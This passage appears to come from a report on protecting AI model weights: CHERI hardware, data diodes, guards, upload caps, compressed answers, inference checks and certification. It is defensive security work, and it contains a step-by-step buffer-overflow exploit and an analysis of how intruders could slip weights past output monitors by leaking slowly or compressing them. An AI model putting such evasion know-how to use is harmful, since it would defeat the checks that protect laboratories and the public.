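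To prevent forgery, each capability has a 129th bit, called the tag, stored where programs cannot address it. The processor keeps the tag set only while software follows the rules. If an ordinary instruction writes to any of the capability's 16 bytes, the processor clears the tag, and any later attempt to use the capability fails. An attacker who writes the right 128 bits into memory therefore still does not have a working pointer.

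Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs that the instruction set of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, enforces CHERI's central rules. The proofs cover only the specification of the instructions, so an error in the chip's circuits could still break the protection.

### A buffer overflow, with and without CHERI

Suppose a server program sets aside 64 bytes, at addresses 4096 to 4159, for a user's name. The bytes from 4160 onwards hold a pointer to the function the program will run next. The programmer forgot to check the name's length. On an ordinary processor, an attacker can exploit this mistake as follows.

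1. The attacker sends a "name" of 72 bytes.
2. The program copies all of it. The first 64 bytes fill the buffer, and the last eight replace the pointer.
3. The program jumps to the address that the attacker chose.

On a CHERI processor, the program writes to the buffer through a capability with *b* = 4096 and *t* = 4160. The 65th byte would go to address 4160, which is outside the bounds, so the processor raises an exception and the operating system normally stops the program. The attack crashes the program but does not expose the laboratory's weights. If some other flaw let the attacker overwrite the pointer, the write would clear the pointer's tag and the jump would fail.

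By default, CHERI compilers give a data structure one set of bounds for all its fields. A buffer overflow can therefore still change a plain value in a neighbouring field of the same structure, such as a flag that marks the user as an administrator. Developers can turn on separate bounds for each field. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured no loss of speed from doing so, but it stops some older code from working.

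CHERI has more trouble with use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using a pointer after freeing the memory it points to. The old capability remains valid, but the memory may now hold something else. CHERI keeps no central list of capabilities, so cancelling one means searching memory and registers for every copy, as *PICASSO* (2026) explains. The system quarantines freed memory until the search is complete. In *CHERI* (2024), an overview by the project's developers, Watson, Chisnall and colleagues concede that this is impractical for the stack, where functions keep their short-lived variables. The 2023 release of CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, protected ordinary programs against use-after-free errors but not its own kernel. Morello Linux has no such protection.

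### Confining a driver or a library

Bounds checks catch a programmer's mistakes, but a compartment should also contain code that is hostile. The operating system starts a library or driver with capabilities only for its own code and data and the buffers it needs. The code cannot make a pointer to anything else because it has no capability to derive one from.

Compartments still have to call one another, and CHERI lets them do so through sealed capabilities, which code can hold and pass on but not use or alter. *PRISM* (2026) describes a special instruction that jumps to an entry point in the other compartment and unseals that compartment's data at the same time. The caller cannot start halfway through the other compartment's code or read its data directly.

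If a network driver in an ordinary kernel has a flaw in the code that reads incoming packets, an attacker who exploits it gains access to all of the kernel's memory, including any buffers that hold weights. If the driver runs in a compartment, the attacker gains only the packet buffers and control of the network card. Even that can be dangerous, because the driver controls which memory the card copies, and the processor's capability checks do not cover the card's reads. The host therefore also needs an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, and the driver must have no control over the IOMMU.

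Software for CHERI compartments is not ready for this job. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) describes how a malicious library with no system privileges escaped its compartment and took a private key from the main program. The same attack could target the key to a model's weights. The fault lies in how the operating systems use capabilities, so better software could fix it on the same hardware.

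### How many flaws CHERI would have stopped

Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, reviewed all the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other measures, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. Much of this comes from protection against use-after-free errors. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) puts the share at about 43 per cent with bounds checks and existing measures, and almost 70 per cent when the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data, also has use-after-free protection. A study of open-source desktop software by CHERI's own developers put it at 74 per cent, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*.

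These figures are judgements about old bugs found on machines without CHERI. Someone attacking a CHERI machine would look for different bugs. Joly and colleagues tried this and wrote working exploits against CheriBSD. They consider CHERI much better at enforcing bounds than at preventing use-after-free errors or type confusion.

If memory errors make up 70 per cent of serious flaws and CHERI stops two thirds of those errors, it stops slightly under half of all serious flaws. That would be a large improvement for most companies. An OC5 attacker could still succeed with one of the remaining flaws, though with fewer to choose from, the attacker may have to chain several together. CHERI also does not encrypt memory, so it would not have stopped TEE.fail. Arm did not design Morello to resist speculative execution attacks, and a reply in *microarchitectural attacks*, a thread on Arm's community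 site, calls any such resistance "entirely coincidental".

### Speed and memory on Morello

Arm built Morello by adding CHERI to the Neoverse N1, a core that cloud companies use in their servers. Morello has four cores running at 2.5 gigahertz, and adding CHERI enlarged the cores and caches by less than 6 per cent.

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, tested Morello on part of SPECint 2006, a standard set of programs. The programs took about 15 per cent longer in a mode that relaxes some protection to avoid a weakness in Morello's branch prediction, and 28 per cent longer with full protection. Correcting two further weaknesses in the design reduced the 15 per cent slowdown to 5.7 per cent, and the researchers estimate 1.8 to 3.0 per cent for a mature chip. The estimate comes from running ordinary code with pointers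 padded to double size, so it assumes that better engineering can remove nearly every other source of slowdown. The team includes CHERI's designers and Arm staff, who have an interest in a low figure.

Outside researchers have since tested a wider range of programs on real boards. In *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, Sun, Singer and Wang (2025) ran 20 programs, including software for language models.

| Program | Task | Slowdown | Measured by |
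|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Generating text with a 7-billion-weight model | 1.3% | Sun and colleagues |
| LadyBugDB | Graph database queries | Negligible | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| Redis | Looking up and storing data in memory | 5% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| LevelDB | Looking up and storing data in memory | 53% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| SQLite | Standard database speed test | 61% | Sun and colleagues |
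| QuickJS | Running 18,612 JavaScript programs | 166% | Sun and colleagues |

The measured slowdown depends as much on the test as on the program. Meignan--Masson and colleagues also ran SQLite, but with a different set of transactions, and found no measurable slowdown.

Most of the unavoidable overhead comes from the size of capabilities. Programs that store many pointers fill the processor's caches sooner, and the most pointer-heavy databases needed up to 66 per cent more memory. Model weights are numbers rather than pointers, so a two-terabyte model would take up almost the same space on a CHERI host, which is consistent with the good result for llama.cpp.

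The QuickJS result is more worrying for AI hosts because QuickJS is an interpreter, and serving programs such as vLLM rely heavily on Python, which also runs in an interpreter. Neither study tested Python. If Python slowed down as much as QuickJS did, GPUs could spend more time waiting for the host's commands, unless the software recorded the commands in each step and submitted them together as one.

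### Porting an AI host

Watson, Chisnall and colleagues report that adapting six million lines of desktop software took three staff-months and changed about 1,600 lines, or 0.026 per cent. Most problems come from code that stores a pointer in an ordinary integer, which has no room for the bounds or the tag. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to a larger share of its lines, 1.4 per cent, because a kernel manages memory directly.

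The number of lines changed can make a port look easier than it is. Meignan--Masson and colleagues got Redis working on CHERI by adding 140 lines and removing 33. Their port of DuckDB, another database, ran only simple queries. They could not port MySQL because they found no CHERI version of OpenSSL, the cryptographic library it depends on.

The kernel is the most promising part of an AI host's software to port to CHERI. AI clusters generally run Linux, and a Morello version exists outside the main Linux project. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so other people could port that too. But the CUDA libraries, which programs use to access the GPU, are largely closed. A program that uses capabilities for all its pointers needs libraries that do the same, so NVIDIA would have to recompile CUDA. Until it did, any serving program that loaded CUDA would have to use ordinary pointers,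 without most of CHERI's protection. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* records that NVIDIA has announced CUDA for RISC-V, but a version for ordinary RISC-V chips would not use capabilities.

PyTorch and vLLM are open source, and much of their C++ code might need little more than recompiling. The Python interpreter and the compilers that generate code while a model runs would probably need more work, as language runtimes generally do.

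A CHERI host does not protect code on the GPU. It checks only the instructions that the host executes, while the GPU executes its own instructions on its own memory, with ordinary pointers. A buffer overflow in a GPU program could leak weights from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) whatever processor the host had. CHERI also would not stop a composition attack by a malicious administrator, because every command could come from software that stayed within its memory bounds.

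### What is on sale in late 2026

Nobody sells a server processor with CHERI. Morello comes closest, but *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) notes that Arm made only a limited number of the boards, for research. Morello has four cores, while the ordinary Arm server in Meignan--Masson and colleagues' tests had 192.

The CHERI chip closest to being a commercial product is ICENI, a microcontroller from the British company SCI Semiconductor. It uses CHERIoT, a small version of CHERI that Microsoft designed for embedded devices. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) announced mass production for 2026. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026), which relies on the company's own figures, reports that by September SCI had made its first devices, taken orders worth more than £2 million and raised £5 million to increase production. Such a chip could guard keys or control a device but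 could not run an AI host.

Larger designs exist mainly as prototypes. Shaw (2026), in *CHERI performance*, tested Codasip's 64-bit X730 processor design on an FPGA. The open CVA6-CHERI core can start two instructions at once, and Woodruff (2026), in *CVA6 CHERI Performance*, describes continuing work on its speed and caches. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the technology, reports in *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that most adopters are still evaluating it or building prototypes. The group lists limited production silicon and weak commercial demand among the main barriers.

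The RISC-V standard is also unfinished. In May 2026 RISC-V International listed the draft as "Stable", meaning that only limited changes are likely, but it still had to pass a freeze, an architectural review and 30 days of public comment. The part for hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, was still experimental, and a host that offers confidential virtual machines would probably need it. LLVM (2026), a widely used compiler toolkit, gained its first code supporting the standard the same month.

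### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most memory errors, works on the chips that laboratories already own. The usual objection is the cost of rewriting millions of lines of C and C++. That objection has weakened since Watson, Chisnall and colleagues made it in 2024, because AI agents can now write proofs of more than a million lines. Laboratories can also write new components in Rust and leave the old code alone. But they cannot rewrite NVIDIA's closed libraries, and Rust does not confine a library that an attacker has corrupted.

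Memory tagging is another option that laboratories can buy now. Arm's version gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and puts a matching tag in the pointer. The processor stops an access if the two differ. Meignan--Masson and colleagues compared it with CHERI, running each test case 200 times.

| | Arm memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Available hardware | Commercial servers | Research boards |
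| Out-of-bounds accesses caught | 89% | All |
| Use-after-free errors caught | 88% | Only if the system cancels old capabilities |
| Stack overflows caught | No | Yes |
| Lines added or removed in Redis | 83 | 173 |
| Slowdown, Redis | 1% | 5% |
| Slowdown, LevelDB | 7% | 53% |

Memory tagging costs less and is a sensible purchase for hosts today, but it stops each attack only with some probability, so a persistent attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of slipping through, 20 independent attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts would crash programs and alert a careful operator, but an attacker might spread them over many machines. Linux also cannot tag memory that maps a file directly, which is how some programs load weights.

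Removing the host from the trusted computing base would protect the weights most, because a memory error on the host would then expose only encrypted data. Neither the accelerators needed for this nor CHERI server processors are on sale, and both require new chips. A laboratory that can influence only one chip design should therefore choose the accelerator. A CHERI host would still help to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage, but these are weaker reasons to wait for a new server processor.

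CHERI makes more sense in the small processors that remain in the trusted base once the host is removed from it, such as roots of trust and the RISC-V control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs. The CHERIoT Ibex core extends the same Ibex core that OpenTitan uses. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) gives its size as the equivalent of 90,000 logic gates, 11 per cent more than the 81,000 of an Ibex with conventional memory protection. A core of this size takes up a tiny part of an accelerator. The same presentation describes an open 64-bit secure enclave with CHERI that is designed to sit inside a larger chip and run a full operating system. A prototype design is public, and the project will continue until 2028.

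## Fast one-way links and limits on what leaves the cluster

Even a cluster of flawless machines has to take in training data, code and requests, and send out answers and logs. An attacker can use the incoming traffic to break in and the outgoing traffic to steal the weights. For at least 15 years, state hackers have been breaking into networks with no outside connection, according to a review by the security company ESET that RAND cites. Designs for SL5 therefore control the direction, content and volume of traffic separately.

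### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass, one for each direction. Each strand has a laser at one end and a light detector at the other. A data diode has only one strand, so the receiving side has no physical means of sending anything back, and no software flaw can reverse the flow.

Data diodes are already fast. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent 1U* (2025) describes one that carries up to 100 gigabits per second. It is made of two commercial network cards, each in its own small server, joined by a one-way fibre.

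Most network software does not work over such a link. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, requires the sender to request a connection, the receiver to accept, and the sender to confirm. A diode blocks the acceptance, so the transfer never starts. The sender also relies on acknowledgements to learn which packets were lost and how fast the receiver can take more. Diode makers usually solve this with a pair of intermediary programs called proxies.

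1. The sender's computer opens a normal connection to a proxy on its own side, which acknowledges the data.
2. The proxy removes the TCP wrapping and sends the contents through the diode in numbered packets that need no reply.
3. A second proxy on the far side reassembles the contents and opens a new connection to the destination.

One-way products can therefore support protocols designed for two-way links. ST Engineering's *CyberTransporter 5000 series*, for example, lists TCP, FTP and HTTP. But the acknowledgement the sender receives means only that the first proxy has the file, so nobody on the sending side finds out if the diode loses a packet.

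The sender must therefore include enough extra data for the receiver to repair losses on its own. The simplest way is to send everything twice. Suppose a laboratory sends one terabyte as a billion packets, and the link loses one packet in 10,000. A single transmission would lose about 100,000 packets. Sending two copies doubles the transfer time and still leaves about ten packets missing from both, since 10⁹ × (10⁻⁴)² = 10.

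Error-correcting codes do much better. The sender takes 100 packets of data and computes five repair packets from them, in such a way that any 100 of the 105 are enough to rebuild the group. The receiver fails only if it loses six or more, and the probability of that is roughly

C(105, 6) × (10⁻⁴)⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵,

where C(105, 6) is the number of ways to choose six packets from 105. The file contains ten million groups, so the chance of any failure is about one in 60 million, at a cost of 5 per cent more data.

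This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but they often come in bursts, for example when the receiving server cannot write to its drives fast enough. Engineers therefore spread each group's packets over time and keep the sending rate below what the receiver can always handle. The receiver checks each finished file against a digital fingerprint sent with it. If they don't match, staff have to request the file by another route or wait for a scheduled repeat.

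A diode that points into the cluster prevents the weights from leaving over that link. An outward diode keeps attackers from sending commands in, and RAND recommends using one to copy monitoring logs to a separate isolated network, where an intruder cannot edit them. However, the weights can still leave through an outward diode, and at 100 gigabits per second a two-terabyte model would take less than three minutes.

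### Inspecting the content

A diode carries a malicious file as readily as a harmless one. A cross-domain solution, also called a guard, adds inspection. C4ISRNET's *Defensive cyber operation enclaves can support secure sharing of data* (2022) explains that guards can automate transfers in both directions between networks of different classification levels. Electronic Design gives the basic order for such a transfer, which is to clean and scan the data, then send them through a diode. For an image, the steps would be roughly as follows.

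1. Break the protocol. The guard ends the incoming connection and keeps only the file, so malformed packets never reach the protected network.
2. Rebuild the content. The guard decodes the image into a grid of pixels and writes a new file from the grid. Code hidden in the structure of the old file is lost.
3. Filter. The guard checks the new file against rules on format, size and sensitivity.
4. Release. The guard sends the file through a diode to a second machine, which can check it again before delivering it.

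The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets design rules for guards under the name "Raise the Bar". According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, all traffic to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must pass through a mechanism that enforces one-way transfer in hardware. A guard that handles both directions therefore needs a separate path for each. Owl Cyber Defense's *Fusion V5* (2021) describes an appliance that fits two guards and four diodes into a single rack slot.

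Boeing, which makes a guard called HardwareWall, sums up the rules for filters as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable). Every file must go through several filters, with no route around them, and a flaw in one filter must not disable the next. Boeing's guard also isolates its internal machines from one another in hardware. These are vendors' descriptions of the rules, but they agree on the main point, that designers should not trust any single piece of software to separate two networks. Government approval of such guards also takes a long time.

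### What an AI cluster has to move

The table compares the speed of Owl's diode with the traffic of a large cluster. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. The checkpoint is for a two-terabyte model, and the other amounts are illustrative.

| Traffic | Direction | Amount | Time at 100 gigabits per second | What an inspection has to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for training | In | 10 terabytes | 13 minutes | Passages planted to change the model's behaviour |
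| Images and video for training | In | 10 petabytes | 9 days | The same, and attacks on the software that decodes them |
| Code | In | 1 gigabyte | Under a second | Flaws and hidden functions |
| Answers | Out | 170 gigabytes a day | 14 seconds | Weights disguised as text |
| Logs | Out | 100 gigabytes a day | 8 seconds | Weights disguised as log entries |
| Checkpoint | Out | 2 terabytes | Under 3 minutes | Any attempt to send it |

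A single commercial diode could carry everything in the table. Inspection is much slower for rich content, because decoding and rewriting a video takes far more work than checking a short message in a fixed format. A guard that could rebuild video at one gigabit per second would take two and a half years to process the ten petabytes. The laboratory would need 100 such guards to match the diode's speed, which would be expensive but possible, since different guards can work on different files.

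More guards would not help with attacks that survive the rebuilding. Rewriting a file removes malformed data aimed at the program that opens it, but a document written to corrupt a model is just as harmful after the guard has turned it into plain text. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require human review as well as automated checks when screening outside data. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need nearly 13,000 years to read ten terabytes of text, so people could review only a tiny sample and whatever the software flagged. A guard can check the signature on code, but the laboratory has to test the code beforehand.

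The laboratory also has few places to put its filters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* notes that the networks connecting accelerators have no points for inspecting traffic or enforcing rules. For now, the laboratory has to do both at the edge of the cluster.

### Capping the volume

Outgoing data are harder to inspect than incoming data because an intruder inside the cluster can disguise the weights as almost anything. A limit on the volume of outgoing data works even if nobody recognises the disguise. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for such a limit in 2024, based on the size of the weights. The bandwidth limit on the Task Force's Weight Enclaves uses the same idea. Such limits work only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

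The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the permitted rate. One of RAND's examples is a server on which researchers may run any code they like, but which returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to

400 kilobytes × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 gigabytes a year,

so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leave. (RAND gives the rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 100 bytes.)

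RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, the researchers could remove 50 gigabytes a month, or one terabyte in 20 months. This allowance is far looser than the hourly limit and exceeds RAND's own suggestion that such a server release less than 1 per cent of the weights' size each year. The SL4 benchmark limits all continuous connections combined to about 5 per cent a year. At SL5, RAND would let up to 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network by all routes, on storage devices that can hold at most a hundredth of the model.

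A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, and that a quarter of a model might in some cases be enough to be dangerous. It advises laboratories to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they appear. Even that may be too optimistic, since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could shrink stolen weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance.

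| Limit on output | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of it | Time for a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| 5% of a 1-terabyte model a year | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| A public service sending 1 million tokens a second | 6 days | 14 hours | 83 minutes |

If frontier model weights can be compressed by a factor of 100, a cap of 50 gigabytes a month is too high for SL5, although RAND also requires several people to approve each transfer. Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, so the factor for a frontier model is uncertain. A cautious laboratory would set its cap for the worst case from the start, because lowering it later would disrupt work that had come to depend on the higher rate.

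The hardware for a low cap is simple. A cap of five per cent of a terabyte a year is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than many dial-up modems of the 1990s. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth. A transmitter whose clock fixes its speed would also work, because software could not make it faster. Choosing the cap is harder, and Thiergart and colleagues list the thresholds among their open questions.

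### Public services and internal research

A laboratory cannot set the cap below the amount of data its customers need. If a service produces a million tokens a second and each takes two bytes, it sends out

1,000,000 × 2 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 173 gigabytes a day,

or one terabyte in about six days. Real services may be larger. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, so a cap that allowed this much would hold back a one-terabyte model for only a day. A reader of the post put the figure at one to ten terabytes a day for each data centre, with models of the same size, which leads to a similar result.

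Limits on individual customers add little protection. One account receiving 100 tokens a second would need about 158 years to collect a terabyte, but 10,000 accounts could together do it in six days.

Another reader objected that an attacker could not take over all of a company's output for a day without anyone noticing. Rinberg and colleagues agreed. In their view, the cap prevents a theft that is over before anyone can respond, and monitoring has to catch slower ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only a small part of the traffic, which stretches the theft over weeks or months.

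Internal research is easier to protect because the laboratory decides what has to leave the enclave. Ten thousand copies of a model working as automated researchers, each writing 100 tokens a second, would produce a million tokens a second, as much as the public service. But most of this would be intermediate reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting that reasoning, combining results before release, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments that less capable models outside would carry out. If only 1 per cent of the text left the enclave, a terabyte would take 19 months to leave instead of six days.

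Laboratories can also move systems that need a lot of the model's output into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. But this puts more software next to the weights, in a zone that is supposed to contain as little as possible.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them "incredibly useful" and thought laboratories could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to such work. The arithmetic supports the first group on internal research, where a laboratory can cut its output a hundredfold, and the second group on large public services. Which group is right about the cases in between depends mainly on how far a thief can compress the weights, which nobody has established for a frontier model.

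### Shrinking the answers

The laboratory could lower its cap on outgoing data if it compressed the public service's answers inside the protected area and restored them outside it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to compress text with language models.

The first method compresses text without loss by using a language model to predict each next word. The better the prediction, the fewer bits it takes to record the actual word. With small adjustments for different subjects, this method reduced chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their original size. In the second method, the model rewrites its answer as briefly as possible before the text is compressed, which reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3 per cent.

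The third method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary because an identical copy of the small model inside can generate the same ones. Only the ten one-bit answers leave, which amount to between 0.06 and 0.4 per cent of a full answer.

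| Method | Share of original size | Time for 1 terabyte to leave, if the service normally sends 1 terabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Lossless compression | 9% | 11 days |
| Short rewriting, then compression | 3% | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 8 months to 4.6 years |

The method in the last row is not yet practical, because a customer who pays for the large model would often receive answers close to the small model's. Rinberg and colleagues let Anthropic's small Haiku model ask its large Opus model ten questions. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from Haiku's extra thinking rather than from Opus's answers. On a set of school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku corrected 23 per cent with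 Opus's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Haiku did better with its own answers than with Opus's.

The two copies of the small model must also behave identically, but GPUs often give slightly different results for the same calculation. Engineers would have to remove that variation or send extra bits to correct it.

Compression also helps the thief, possibly more than the laboratory. Under a cap set for answers compressed to 3 per cent of their normal size, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 33 days. That would fall to eight hours if the thief could compress the weights a hundredfold.

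### Checking the answers

Another approach is to check that each answer came from the model. A language model picks each token by a weighted random choice, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the laboratory fixes the seed in advance, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have chosen. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of those choices.

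Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built such a check and tested it on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. Small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a token without any tampering, so the check has to accept tokens that scored almost as high as the expected one. On a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3, it left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The check takes less computation than generating the answer, because the server can process the whole text in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

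The 2025 study judged tokens individually and left operators to decide when many slightly suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every harmless stream of 250 answers and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

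Their own method adds up evidence across answers. It is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, provided the traffic resembles the harmless answers used to calibrate it. It caught every attack by intruders who did not know the seed, typically after six to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed could still avoid detection by leaking slowly. On one model, the method missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token across all 250 answers.

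At a million tokens a second, a leak of that size would take more than eight years to remove a terabyte, but only about a month to remove a hundredth of that. A monitor that ran for longer might well catch the leak first. Small secrets are harder to protect this way, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. A 32-byte encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens to leak, so neither a cap nor a check on answers can replace hardware that keeps keys away from the software.

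The trusted server also has to hold the weights, which gives an attacker another machine to target. Rinberg and colleagues propose running it on separate hardware and software, so that an OC5 attacker would have to compromise both systems. A laboratory that bought the same accelerators for both would lose part of that protection.

### Links between sites

The SL5 network may span several data centres and offices, but the Task Force bans direct links between Weight Enclaves to prevent a loophole in the cap. Two enclaves training a model together would need a fast link, and an intruder could tap that link or use it to move the weights to the less protected building.

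Sites on the wider SL5 network communicate through inline network encryptors, devices that encrypt everything leaving a building and decrypt everything entering it. Each connection needs at least two in series, from different manufacturers, following an NSA principle called the Rule of Two. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one product must still break the other. Both need independent validation, and laboratories that work with the government may be able to obtain stronger NSA-certified models. Cables carrying Weight Enclave traffic beyond the secure area also need physical protection against tapping, even though the traffic is encrypted.

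The Task Force's rule addresses flaws in a supplier's firmware, hardware or handling of keys, but it does not require different algorithms, so devices from different manufacturers can still use the same mathematics. A weakness like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could then affect both devices at once. Requiring the two devices to use different mathematical methods for key agreement would improve the rule at little cost.

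Pairs of encryptors also make the link less reliable. A connection with two at each end depends on four devices, and if any of them fails, the link has to shut down to avoid sending data with less protection. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to add spare devices without weakening the protection.

The ban on links between enclaves affects training most. If two sites trained the two-terabyte model together and exchanged updates after every ten-second step, they would make 8,640 exchanges a day. The Task Force's speculative alternative, a daily exchange on encrypted drives, allows only one exchange a day. Even a training method that needed an exchange only every 500 steps would require about 17 a day.

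The problem is delay, so larger drives would not solve it. A courier who delivers two terabytes a day already matches a continuous link of 185 megabits per second. But each site would train for a day without the other's updates, and their versions of the model would diverge. The drives would also need guarding in transit, since each update contains as many numbers as the model itself and could reveal much about it.

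Serving a finished model from several sites is far easier than training one across them, because the weights have to travel only once. A laboratory that follows the draft standard would therefore probably train each frontier model at one site and send copies to the others. The largest model it could train would then depend on how much computing hardware it could house, power and guard at a single site.

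## Certification regimes and whether they fit AI infrastructure

A laboratory that buys an encryptor, a data diode or an accelerator can rarely examine the whole design. Governments and banks have the same problem and usually rely on certificates from independent testers. Existing certification schemes work best for small devices that change slowly.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate confirms that one version of a product, in one configuration, meets a stated set of requirements. For example, a certificate for an encryptor might cover hardware revision B with firmware 2.1, running in its approved mode in a locked room. If the operator installs firmware 2.2 or leaves the room unlocked, the certificate no longer applies.

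A certificate also covers only specified threats. Under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, the vendor writes a "security target" that lists the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. A vendor can leave out physical attacks, as AMD and Intel do in their threat models for confidential computing, and still earn a certificate.

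Even the strictest Common Criteria evaluation does not require a product to resist an OC5 attacker. Evaluators score the difficulty of an attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack gets 19 points if it takes more than six months and another 8 if it needs experts from several fields. An OC5 operation that meets both conditions scores at least 27, and no product has to resist an attack that scores 25 or more.

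### The main regimes

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level mainly means the evaluators saw more evidence. At EAL1 they test the product against its description, at EAL4 they also study the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply a formally verified design. The American scheme, which the NSA runs, has largely replaced the levels with fixed lists of requirements for each type of product.

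FIPS 140-3 covers only the cryptographic module, the part of a product that holds keys and encrypts data. Level 1 requires approved algorithms that work correctly. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when someone has tampered with the module. At Level 3, the module must erase its keys if someone opens its cover, and at Level 4 it must detect break-in attempts from any direction.

The NSA evaluates Type 1 equipment itself, for use with classified information. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but only the government and its contractors can obtain the equipment. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme is a faster alternative that lets government customers protect classified data with two independent layers of certified commercial products. The Task Force took its Rule of Two for encryptors from this programme. A private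 laboratory can copy the two-layer design but needs a government customer to get NSA approval.

Governments also accredit whole facilities. For rooms that hold classified intelligence, an official approves the construction plan, then inspects the walls, locks, alarms and shielding. A company needs a government sponsor to apply.

| Regime | Who tests | Main evidence | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
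| Common Criteria | Commercial laboratories, supervised by a national body | Security target, design documents and tests, with source code and proofs at higher levels | About six months in the American scheme, often much longer at high levels | Each laboratory negotiates its price |
| FIPS 140-3 | An accredited laboratory, then NIST | Algorithm tests, documents, code review and physical tests | About a year in 2025, less now | $16,000 to $19,000 to NIST, plus laboratory and consultants |
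| NSA Type 1 | The NSA | Full access to the design, judged against largely secret requirements | No public figure | No public figure |
| Commercial Solutions for Classified | Common Criteria laboratories for the products, the NSA for the combination | A certificate for each product and a design that follows an NSA template | Depends on whether certified products are already on sale | Mostly the products and their installation |
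| Facility accreditation | A government official | Construction plan and inspection | Runs alongside construction | Mostly construction |

### From laboratory to certificate

FIPS 140-3 has the best public records, so it is possible to follow a single product, such as the security engine in Amazon's Nitro network cards, through the certification process.

The vendor first hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and writes a report. According to Lawlor (2025), there are 23 such laboratories worldwide, and the testing itself takes two to four months. The laboratory submits its report to NIST, which runs the programme with the Canadian government. NIST reviews the report and, once the laboratory has answered its questions, issues a certificate that is generally valid for five years.

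The table follows the Nitro module through NIST's part of the process and also shows a more recent module from NVIDIA's Vera processor. The data for each module comes from its sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an archive of NIST's daily lists.

| Stage at NIST | Amazon Nitro, from May 2025 | NVIDIA Vera, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the fee and waiting for a reviewer | 329 days | 26 days |
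| First review | 25 days | At least 51 days |
| Laboratory answers NIST's comments | 9 days | Not yet reached |
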